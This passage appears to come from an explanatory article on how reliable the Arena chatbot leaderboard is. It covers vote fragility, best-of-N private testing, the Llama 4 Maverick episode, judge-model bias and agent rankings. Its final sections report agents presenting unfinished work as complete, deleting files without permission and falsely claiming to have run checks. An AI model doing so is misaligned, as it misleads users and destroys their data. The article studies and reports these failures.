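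More votes also cannot correct for a change in the voters' standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines a rise in "both are bad" votes on Arena, which make up 17.0% of the data. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and the site, it attributes the rest of the rise to the voters.

This can affect scores because such votes count as ties. Suppose a model wins 60% of the battles that have a winner. If 30% of all battles have no winner, its overall win rate is 57%, a lead of about 49 points. If the share without a winner rises to 40%, the win rate falls to 56% and the lead to 42 points, although neither model has changed.

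The Bradley–Terry model is another source of error, and collecting more votes does not remove it. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. They suggest that when two answers are nearly alike, voters focus on the few details that differ. A correction improved the predicted odds but barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the error matters more to a company comparing its new version with its old one than to someone reading the ranks.

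### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change Arena's top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to check the result. In a public set of 57,477 votes, removing two put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

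In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. Surprising results like these have the most influence in a Bradley–Terry fit. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nine times as much as a win raises it.

Even so, one vote has little effect. For a model with 5,000 battles against similar opponents, removing such a loss raises its score by about 0.13 points. Two votes can change the leader only if the top two models are almost exactly tied, and Arena's confidence intervals are meant to show such ties.

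Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ranks based on confidence intervals. Removing 29 selected votes, or 0.05%, changed which models shared first place, though this counts as a change even if one more model joins the tie. Removing votes at random had much less effect. The top model stayed first in 77% of trials when they removed 1% of the votes (about 575) and in 97% when they removed 0.1%.

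Rankings based on a judge model's verdicts were not consistently more robust than those based on human votes. In one set of Arena battles judged by a model, removing nine of 49,938 verdicts changed which model ranked first. Changing the leader in MT-Bench's human votes required removing 92 of 3,355. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's robustness to its expert voters and carefully written questions, but its six models also differed widely in strength, which makes any ranking harder to change.

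The follow-up *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) used a stricter test, in which two neighbouring models had to swap places and their new confidence intervals could not overlap. Across seven datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes as a simple swap. In the same set of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing 30 carefully chosen votes changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 model pairs, and 30 random changes had almost no effect.

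Removing a whole model changed the ranking more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model, with 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which opponents are in the data.

Arena now has far more votes, but new models start with few. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, with 4,255 votes, led Gemini 4 Argon by seven points. By the same arithmetic as above, removing roughly 90 of Carbon's wins would erase that lead. Those wins are about 0.001% of all votes on the board but 2% of Carbon's own. The two models already count as tied because their intervals overlap.

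## Can a developer raise its score without building a better model?

A developer can gain a few Arena points through luck alone, by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best one's score. It can probably gain more by adapting a model to what Arena's visitors ask and like, which may not make the model better at anything else.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) examined both, covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere had models on the leaderboard. The study grew out of Cohere's asking Arena in November 2024 why visitors rarely saw its model Aya Expanse. Cohere learned that some companies were testing several versions privately. The paper discloses all this. Cohere's involvement is a reason to treat the paper's interpretations with more caution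 than its counts, most of which Arena did not dispute.

### The best of 27

Arena gives unreleased models code names. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles and asked the models who had made them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Arena's separate image leaderboard had another 16 from Meta. Academic labs had no private models. Models can misidentify their maker, and companies probably test more just before a launch, so the counts don't show that Meta always tested more than its rivals.

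A company could publish the best version and drop the rest, whose scores stayed private. This raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because the version with the luckiest votes comes out on top. If N versions have the same true score R and independent, normally distributed errors with standard error σ, the expected best score is

R + c(N) × σ

where c(N) is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The rule of thumb for Arena's intervals, ±680/√n, gives a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes.

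| Versions tested | c(N) | Expected excess after 1,000 votes each | Expected excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena reports a similar figure from its own analysis, about 11 points for 50 versions and 3,000 votes. On the leaderboard for 23–29 November 2026, as IT之家 published it, 13 more points would have moved the eighth-place model to third.

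Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Arena is right about the noise, since two copies with intervals this wide should differ by about 12 points on average. But the criticism still stands, because a developer who may publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

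Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097. Their intervals overlap too, but the difference would narrowly reach significance in a direct test, so visitors probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

### What new votes correct

Arena's main defence is that the part of a score due to luck shrinks as visitors keep voting. If Arena pools the votes from before and after release, a version that is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes will be about 6 points too high after 6,000 votes in total and about 1 point too high after 30,000.

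But new votes don't remove real differences between versions. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions average 1200 with a standard deviation of 15, and each version gets 3,000 votes. The best-scoring version should score about 1233, which is 33 points above the average. About 28 of those points are real and 5 are luck. A rival company that submits one typical model with a true score of 1210 will rank below that version, even though the first developer's versions average only 1200.

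Singh and colleagues simulated this kind of reversal, but their estimates of its size are unreliable. They report in one place that 10 versions raise the best score by about 100 points, and in another that 20 versions raise it by about 50. These figures can't come from the same assumptions, because more versions must give a larger gain. Arena rightly objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. With 20 versions, the best score rises by 50 points only if the versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 27, and checking that would require the private scores.

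Arena sees the lasting part of the gain as a benefit. It holds that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model, and The Decoder quotes its operators as calling such optimization for people's preferences "a positive thing". In the example above, the ranking is right about the two released models, since visitors prefer the one with a true score of 1228. Whether that model is better depends on why they prefer it. Private testing selects a more accurate model if the 27 versions differ in accuracy, but a more pleasing one if they differ mainly in length and tone.

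### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, one of its models, Maverick, ranked second on Arena, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison reported this rank in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added the correction that Meta's announcement credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

Arena's rules did not forbid customized models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But readers had no notice that the result did not apply to the public model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena also promised to update its rules and released more than 2,000 of the model's battles. According to The Decoder (2025),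 the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers in these battles, with many emoticons.

Arena then tested the version that Meta had actually released. It ranked below rivals that were already months old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*.

This is strong evidence that tuning a model for voters can move it many places in the ranking. Style probably explains some of the difference, because the experimental version's rank fell when Arena later adjusted for style and tone. How much it explains is unclear, since Meta may have changed more than style. The votes correctly showed that visitors liked the experimental version, but using its score to advertise another model was misleading.

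### Who receives the prompts

Private versions also give a company more data, because a company that runs its own model can collect every prompt sent to it. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from their battles. When Cohere went from one private version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. They also found that a Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while Reka, a small start-up, never exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. Extra battles don't raise a score directly, but they narrow its confidence interval and give the developer more prompts to learn from.

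Arena also disputed the claim that open models had only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. The numbers differ mostly because the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. If open-weight models such as Llama are included, the shares in the paper add up to 38.6%.

### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of such data by training three copies of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters. The copies differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each copy then answered the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of the baseline, Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

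| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the paper's much-quoted gain of 112%. That percentage is large partly because the first copy started low. The same improvement in Bradley–Terry strength would take a model from 50% to 76%, a relative gain of 53%. The improvement is still big, about 200 points on Arena's scale, and three-quarters of it came with the first 30% of Arena data. Singh and colleagues did little to optimize the training, so a company with more data and more attempts might gain more.

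The experiment used no human votes, so it is at most indirect evidence about Arena scores, as Arena objected. The training data and test prompts came from the same site, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The result therefore shows that a model can adapt to the kind of request Arena's users make, as measured by GPT-4o's judgments. Singh and colleagues rely on Arena-Hard's 98.6% correlation with the arena to connect this result to Arena scores. But a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that training which raises one score will raise the other by as much. The training might teach a model habits that improve GPT-4o's judgments of its answers without affecting how people vote.

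Some of the gain would probably still carry over to votes, because visitors keep asking similar things. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% if near-copies are included. Training on one month's prompts should therefore help with the next month's. Arena limits this advantage by capping the most common prompts, which discards about 10% of all votes, according to its changelog.

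Singh and colleagues used MMLU to check whether the model had improved more generally, and concluded from a slight fall in its scores that the gains were specific to Arena's kind of prompt. This check is weak, partly because MMLU scores fell more with 30% Arena data than with 70%, which one would not expect if Arena data were steadily displacing general ability. An exam can also miss real progress in conversation, as MMLU largely did with the small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on chats in 2023. A better check would have people judge answers to open-ended requests from somewhere other than Arena.

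### When models leave the site

A score can also become misleading without any action by the developer, because Arena stops showing older models. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's official list of retired models named only 47. The removals affected 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. Arena still counts the old votes, so a retired model keeps a score based on the prompts users sent while it was active.

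Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of writing prompts and 40% of coding prompts. While A is on the site, 80% of prompts are about writing and the rest are about coding, so A wins 56% of its battles with B and leads it by 42 points. A then leaves the site, B stays, and coding grows to half of all prompts. A new model, C, arrives and ties with B on both kinds of prompt. The leaderboard now places A 42 points above C, although A would also only tie with B on the current mix of prompts. If the share of writing prompts had grown instead, the leaderboard would underrate A.

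The mix of prompts on Arena changed over time. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. This shift could have had little effect on the score of a model that left Arena early.

Singh and colleagues ran a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, and found that removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others. But they gave the models extreme strengths and weaknesses. For example, one model had a 90% chance of beating another on the first task and a 20% chance on the second. The simulation therefore shows that removing a model can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much removals distort Arena's.

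Removing models can do more damage if it cuts the chains of shared opponents that link old and new models. If Arena had removed every old model before adding the first new one, the votes would determine the score gaps within each group but not between them. Adding 100 points to every new model's score would fit the votes just as well. Singh and colleagues show that sparse links produced wrong ranks in a simulation with seven models, but not that Arena's data ever split into separate groups. A complete break is unlikely, because Arena adds and removes models at different times and still counts battles against models it has since removed.

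### Arena's rules since the study

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena answered that it had published its rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. By Arena's count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models in total, so the practice was not confined to Meta. But in its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena also promised to state explicitly in future that every developer may test several versions, and developers who did not know this could not have taken advantage of it.

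The study made five urgent recommendations. The right-hand column compares them with Arena's rules as they stood in October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Not adopted: Arena sends the results to the developer privately |
| Limit the versions each company can test, for example to three at once | No fixed limit, only the site's capacity |
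| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted |
| Choose pairs that most reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

The list of retired models began on 15 June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. In September 2025, Arena also began to mark a score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until the model collects "enough" fresh votes. In its reply to the study, Arena had suggested requiring 2,000 fresh votes, and only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once. The actual rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

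The label warns readers but doesn't correct the score. If a model had 3,000 votes before release and lost the label after 2,000 more, the luck from choosing the best of 27 versions would still add about 8 points to the pooled score. Counting only votes cast after release would remove that luck at once, but the confidence intervals would be wider for the first few weeks.

Other changes address the Maverick problem. Under Arena's rules of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the developer of a model that appears on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. The same rules let developers choose a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. Developers could therefore tune a model without retraining it. On Arena-Hard,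 a request for more detail had raised one Llama model's unadjusted score by nine points. The October rules no longer mention this option.

Deliberate cheating can also distort the rankings. Earlier studies found that dishonest voters can move a model up or down the leaderboard, and since September 2025 Arena has filtered out people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Judge models can also be manipulated, because they sometimes give a good verdict to an answer whose content does not deserve it.

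### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena introduced a paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. Businesses, developers and the labs that build the models pay for detailed analysis of how the site's visitors respond. The service's annualized revenue, which projects the current pace of sales over a year, had passed $30 million by January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and reached $100 million by June. Constantin notes that customers pay according to use, so this income is not guaranteed to recur. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

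Arena has a conflict of interest, because companies that want a high rank on its leaderboard also pay it. TechCrunch raised this with Arena's founders in a podcast, naming OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as sources of money. Their answer was "structural neutrality", which Arena's published rules partly support. Anyone can inspect the code that computes the ranking, and once Arena has begun to test a public model, the model's developer can't stop the test or suppress the score. Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair, since its analysis would be worth little if people stopped believing the leaderboard.

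To check the scores, outsiders need the votes as well as the open code. In 2025 Arena promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July of that year, but in its 2026 rules it promises only "a fraction of the data". With that, outsiders can test the method but can't fully reproduce the published scores.

Singh and colleagues could not test whether payments influence the ranking, because their data end about five months before the paid service began. Arena could favour one company over another without altering any scores, by choosing which models to retire, how often to show the others or when a score stops being preliminary. The service may also widen the information gap between developers. A lab that buys a detailed account of what visitors prefer can use it to tune its next model, while a university group that can't afford one has only what Arena releases publicly.

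## What do these rankings say about model quality?

A high score on Arena-Hard-Auto is evidence that a model is good only if three claims hold:

- The benchmark's ranking matches Arena's.
- Arena's ranking shows which answers users prefer.
- The answers that users prefer are the better ones.

Published correlations support the first claim, at least for models that differ widely in strength. The other two hold fairly well for everyday help with writing, advice and explanations. They hold less well for factual accuracy and professional work, and votes on chat answers barely measure safety.

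A benchmark can agree closely with Arena, and Arena with true quality, even if the benchmark itself is only a moderate guide to quality. If a benchmark's scores correlate at 0.9 with Arena's, and Arena's correlate at 0.8 with true quality, the benchmark's correlation with quality could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98, depending on whether its differences from Arena bring its scores closer to true quality or further from it.

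Arena's AutoEval now closely reproduces the site's live ranking, using a reward model trained on millions of votes to predict which answer people will prefer. A new model answers real prompts from the site, the reward model compares its answers with other models' answers, and Arena's usual calculation turns the predicted votes into a score in under an hour. Arena trained the reward model on data up to April 2026 and tested it on more than 40 models. For models released after April, the rank correlation with the live scores exceeded 0.98. When two models' live scores differed by more than ten points, AutoEval picked the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time. This second result is more informative than the correlation because including models of widely varying quality doesn't inflate it in the same way. However, because the reward model learns from votes, it also learns the voters' mistakes.

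### How the crowd compares with experts

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of Arena's votes by having Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students, whom the paper calls experts, didn't know which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each comparison and checked facts with a search engine. The crowd agreed with an expert 73–83% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 79–90% of the time.

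Because GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its opponents, even careless raters would often agree, so these figures are less reassuring than they look. The "by chance" columns show how often two raters would agree, ignoring ties, if each chose GPT-4-Turbo as often as they really did but in randomly selected battles.

| Raters | Agreement, Llama battles | By chance | Agreement, GPT-3.5 battles | By chance |
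|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

In the Llama battles, the crowd agreed with expert 1 no more often than expected by chance. Someone who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo would have matched each expert more often than the crowd did. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether visitors can tell two good answers apart, which is necessary for ranking today's top models.

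Experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo more often than the crowd did. The crowd chose it over Llama in 81% of battles, while the experts chose it in 87% and 89%. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the crowd's figure was 76% and the experts' were 83% and 89%. On Arena's scale, the experts' votes would have put GPT-4-Turbo roughly 100 points further ahead of each opponent. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the crowd's extra disagreement with the experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If voters overlook every model's errors equally often, the gaps between models shrink and the order stays the same, but the order can change if some models' errors are harder to spot, perhaps because those models sound more confident.

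### Accuracy and votes

In *Factuality in the Arena* (July 2026), Arena measured accuracy separately from preference. It sampled about 130,000 text battles, split the answers into individual claims, and kept those that a web search could settle. Search agents then estimated how likely each of the 1.3 million claims was to be true. The answer with the higher average likelihood won the "factuality battle".

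About 87% of the claims were true, and answers averaged five claims each. If false claims were scattered at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one. False claims probably cluster in answers to difficult questions, so the real share should be lower. Still, errors are common enough that it matters whether voters notice them.

Across models, accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with preference. When Arena gives accuracy more weight, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or stay level, Claude and Gemini models fall or stay level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 falls sharply. Preference scores have risen over time for nearly every company's models, but only OpenAI's flagship models have also become steadily more accurate.

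This is good evidence that a high Arena score doesn't imply high accuracy, but it doesn't show that voters ignore errors. A model that refuses to answer makes no false claims and still loses votes, so the two scores could diverge even if voters punished every error they saw. A more direct test would compare equally helpful answers and estimate how many votes an answer loses when it contains a false claim.

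Arena's combined ranking uses both kinds of result. It looks for the model strengths that minimise

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the fact checks

where w is the weight on accuracy, 25% by default. An answer without checkable claims never loses a factuality battle, and it beats an answer whose claims are false overall. The method has a loophole because it uses averages. An answer with nine true claims and one false one averages about 90%. Ten more obvious facts would raise the average to 95%, although the false claim would still be there. The weight of 25% is also a value judgement, and someone with a medical question may want a much higher one.

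### Whose preferences count

By June 2026, Arena had more than ten million monthly users and had collected 82 million votes. That many votes can make a ranking precise even if the voters aren't representative. For LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model sorted the site's prompts by field. About 28% concerned software and IT, 25% writing and language, and 17% the sciences, with some prompts in more than one field. Only 5.5% looked like questions from experts.

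An occupational ranking may reflect laypeople's preferences. GPT-4o scored highly in LMArena's medicine and healthcare category, but its score fell sharply on expert prompts. The two results cover different prompts, so they don't show that doctors dislike its medical answers, but they are a reason not to treat the medical ranking as a professional judgment.

Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, runs a rival arena and has more information about its voters. It took users' latest job titles from their résumés, sorted them into 12 professions, and found that people in different professions use language models differently. Such data could also show whether nurses and software engineers vote differently on the same medical answers.

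### Where preference is the right test

Defenders of arenas can fairly answer some of these objections by pointing out that the quality of open-ended help depends partly on what the user prefers. If someone asks for a wedding speech and picks the one that sounds more like them, no expert or answer key can show that they chose wrongly. Even after checking the facts, Chiang and colleagues' experts disagreed on 10–20% of battles, mostly because the prompts had no single right answer.

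Style can be part of quality. Arena argues that formatting and prose matter because a chat assistant has to communicate well. A correct explanation is not much use if the reader can't follow it, and a multiple-choice exam would not reveal the problem.

This defence works best when voters can judge an answer by reading it. Someone who asks for a birthday poem knows nearly everything relevant before voting, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may not learn how good the answer was until much later, if ever. Legal and government questions had the lowest accuracy of any field in Arena's fact checks, and few visitors could confirm such answers without research. Developers can also tune their models for votes and select the version visitors like best, so a high score is less informative about anything other than preference.

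### What a judge model's verdict adds

A judge model's preferences matter only if they predict what people want or reflect some real quality of the answers. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted judge models before carefully examining whether they do this. In the social science terms they use, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

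Most early studies defended judge models by showing that their scores correlated with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings may not be valid. They cite SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters assessed five summaries together on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies asked judge models for scores from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or for a choice between two summaries, and some changed or omitted the definition of fluency. Because of these differences, a high correlation doesn't show that the people and the judge model assessed the same thing.

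Arena gives voters no criteria, so a judge model that agrees with them may favor the same answers for good reasons, bad reasons, or both. Chehbouni and colleagues' paper is an argument based on other people's studies, so it shows that the case for judge models is incomplete but does not show that the judges fail.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier paper by Feuer and colleagues, compared judge models' preferences with separate tests of knowledge, safety and instruction following. It found no correlation and concluded that the judges gave style the most weight. Liu and colleagues' later results don't fit the finding on instruction following. Across their 23 models, Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 and the instruction-following test IFEval each had a correlation above 0.9 with the same Arena ranking. Those correlations imply a correlation of at least 0.66 between the two benchmarks. The wide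 range of models probably contributes to this agreement, and the results don't address the findings on knowledge and safety.

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether judges respond to substance by editing scientific claims. Some edits made a claim cover more cases, such as changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made it sound more certain, such as changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". All seven judges detected added certainty less often than broadened scope, by an average of 12 percentage points. Voters in a hurry may well miss added certainty too. If so, a benchmark and an arena would agree in rating an overconfident answer too highly.

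Judge models can also favour their own answers. Arena reported in September 2026 that they choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. For example, if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time as judge.

Low agreement with Arena could mean that a judge model is worse than the voters at recognising good answers, or that it is better. A judge that caught more errors than the voters would also agree with Arena less. Only an outside standard, such as expert ratings or checked facts, can show which is the case. In Chiang and colleagues' check, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 76–81% of the time, about as often as the crowd did.

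### The two designs compared

The table compares Arena's main text ranking with Arena-Hard-Auto.

| Question | Arena's text ranking | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|
| Are the prompts fresh? | Mostly: about 75% of a day's prompts were new in 2024 | No, the set is fixed and public |
| Can it test unreleased checkpoints? | Yes, but each needs many votes | Yes, as many as the developer can pay for |
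| Can a developer repeat a test under the same conditions? | No, because prompts, voters and opponents change | Yes, though some verdicts change |
| Does it cover longer conversations? | Yes, about 18% of prompts in mid-2025 | Not in v0.1 |
| Does it cover other languages? | Yes, nearly half of prompts in mid-2025 | Not in v0.1 |
| Does it check correctness? | Only if voters do, apart from the optional factuality ranking | The judge looks for mistakes but doesn't run code |
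| Does it measure safety? | No | No |
| Does it test long tasks? | No, Arena ranks agents separately | No |
| What does it cost? | Thousands of volunteer votes per model | About $20 per model for v0.1 in 2024 |

A fixed benchmark can show how a change in writing style affects a model's score. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model answered the same 500 prompts with and without a request for more detail, so they could attribute its nine-point gain to the request. On the arena, the prompts, voters and opponents would also have differed, and measuring the effect as precisely would have taken thousands of votes.

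Arena data can show how a model's performance changes over a longer conversation. In LMArena's 2025 data, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did noticeably worse after the first vote in a conversation, while the chat version of GPT-4o barely changed. A benchmark that asks each question once can't detect this difference, however good its judge is.

### Expert prompts and rankings for single prompts

LMArena has responded to criticism of its general ranking by adding narrower ones. Its expert ranking, from November 2025, counts only the 5.5% of prompts that a language model labels as expert-level. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, Grok 4.1 had 1465 points in the general ranking and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460. On expert prompts, Claude led 1545 to 1440, which raises its expected win rate against Grok from 49% to 65%. LMArena picked this pair for its striking contrast, so the typical change is smaller.

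LMArena's expert ranking also spreads the models out more than its overall ranking. To rule out extra noise as the cause, LMArena took random samples with equal numbers of votes. The top 30 models spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. A wider spread makes models easier to separate, but it doesn't show that the order is right.

It is also unclear how many voters are experts. The labelling model's only input is the prompt, so a student who pastes in an exam question can look like a specialist. People who submit specialist questions probably know more about the subject than the average visitor, but LMArena infers this without checking it.

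As outside evidence for its rankings, LMArena compares them with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which human experts assess work from a range of occupations. Five models appear in both rankings. If GDPval includes the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering, only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places, and the Spearman correlation is 0.9. If it includes the version that doesn't, the correlation is 0.6. LMArena calls the result "strong alignment", which is too generous given that it covers only five models and LMArena doesn't know which version was tested.

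*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick et al.) predicts a separate ranking of models for each prompt. A router built on this method, which sends each question to the model with the best predicted result, took first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. This is strong evidence that the method captures real differences in which models visitors prefer for which prompts. It doesn't show that the preferred answers are correct, because both training and testing used the same kind of votes.

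### Rankings for code and agents

Votes on code can reflect correctness more fully. The models in LMArena's Code Arena build whole web applications, and visitors can see when a page doesn't load or a button does nothing, though they can still miss security flaws. The code rankings differ from the general text ranking. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first in text but eighth in web development, according to IT之家.

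Comparing two answers side by side is less practical for jobs with dozens of steps. Arena conversations in the data up to January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns. Arena's agents use tools such as a command line and web search, and in one week of 2026 their sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls. About 32% of those sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens of input.

Arena therefore doesn't ask users to compare agents. As Arena explains in its account of the method, the site assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. The first version, in June 2026, used five signals: whether the user approved the result, whether praise outnumbered complaints, whether the agent handled corrections well, how quickly it recovered from failed commands, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. For each signal,

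effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome across all models

and the overall ranking averages the effects.

Random assignment prevents one model from getting the easier jobs, but it doesn't correct for missing feedback. If one model's disappointed users complain and another's simply leave, the second model will look better than it is. Users can also approve unfinished work. Arena found that agents sometimes present such work as complete, which it calls "bluffing".

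A model's rank depends on which signals the ranking counts. In Arena's *Coding Index* of 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 1487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, Fable scores 1338, eight points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 and four ahead of Opus. Most of its overall lead over Opus must therefore come from other signals, such as praise and response to corrections. Fable's median task costs $33.11 and takes an hour, compared with $8.60 and 26 minutes for Opus, so a developer who cares mainly about finished tasks may not find the difference worth paying for.

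*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang et al., 2026) also argues for watching agents at work. It reports that agents operating a computer lose track of earlier steps in long tasks and make mistakes in fine-grained actions, and that fixed benchmarks miss these failures.

In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which covers some of the safety questions that its votes leave out. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the index checks for actions that the user didn't request, statements credited to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task. In 90,000 sessions with 27 models, Arena found agents that deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks that they hadn't. A user who believed such a claim might well have approved the work. The index covers only part of safety, since an agent could avoid all three behaviours and still help someone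 plan a crime.
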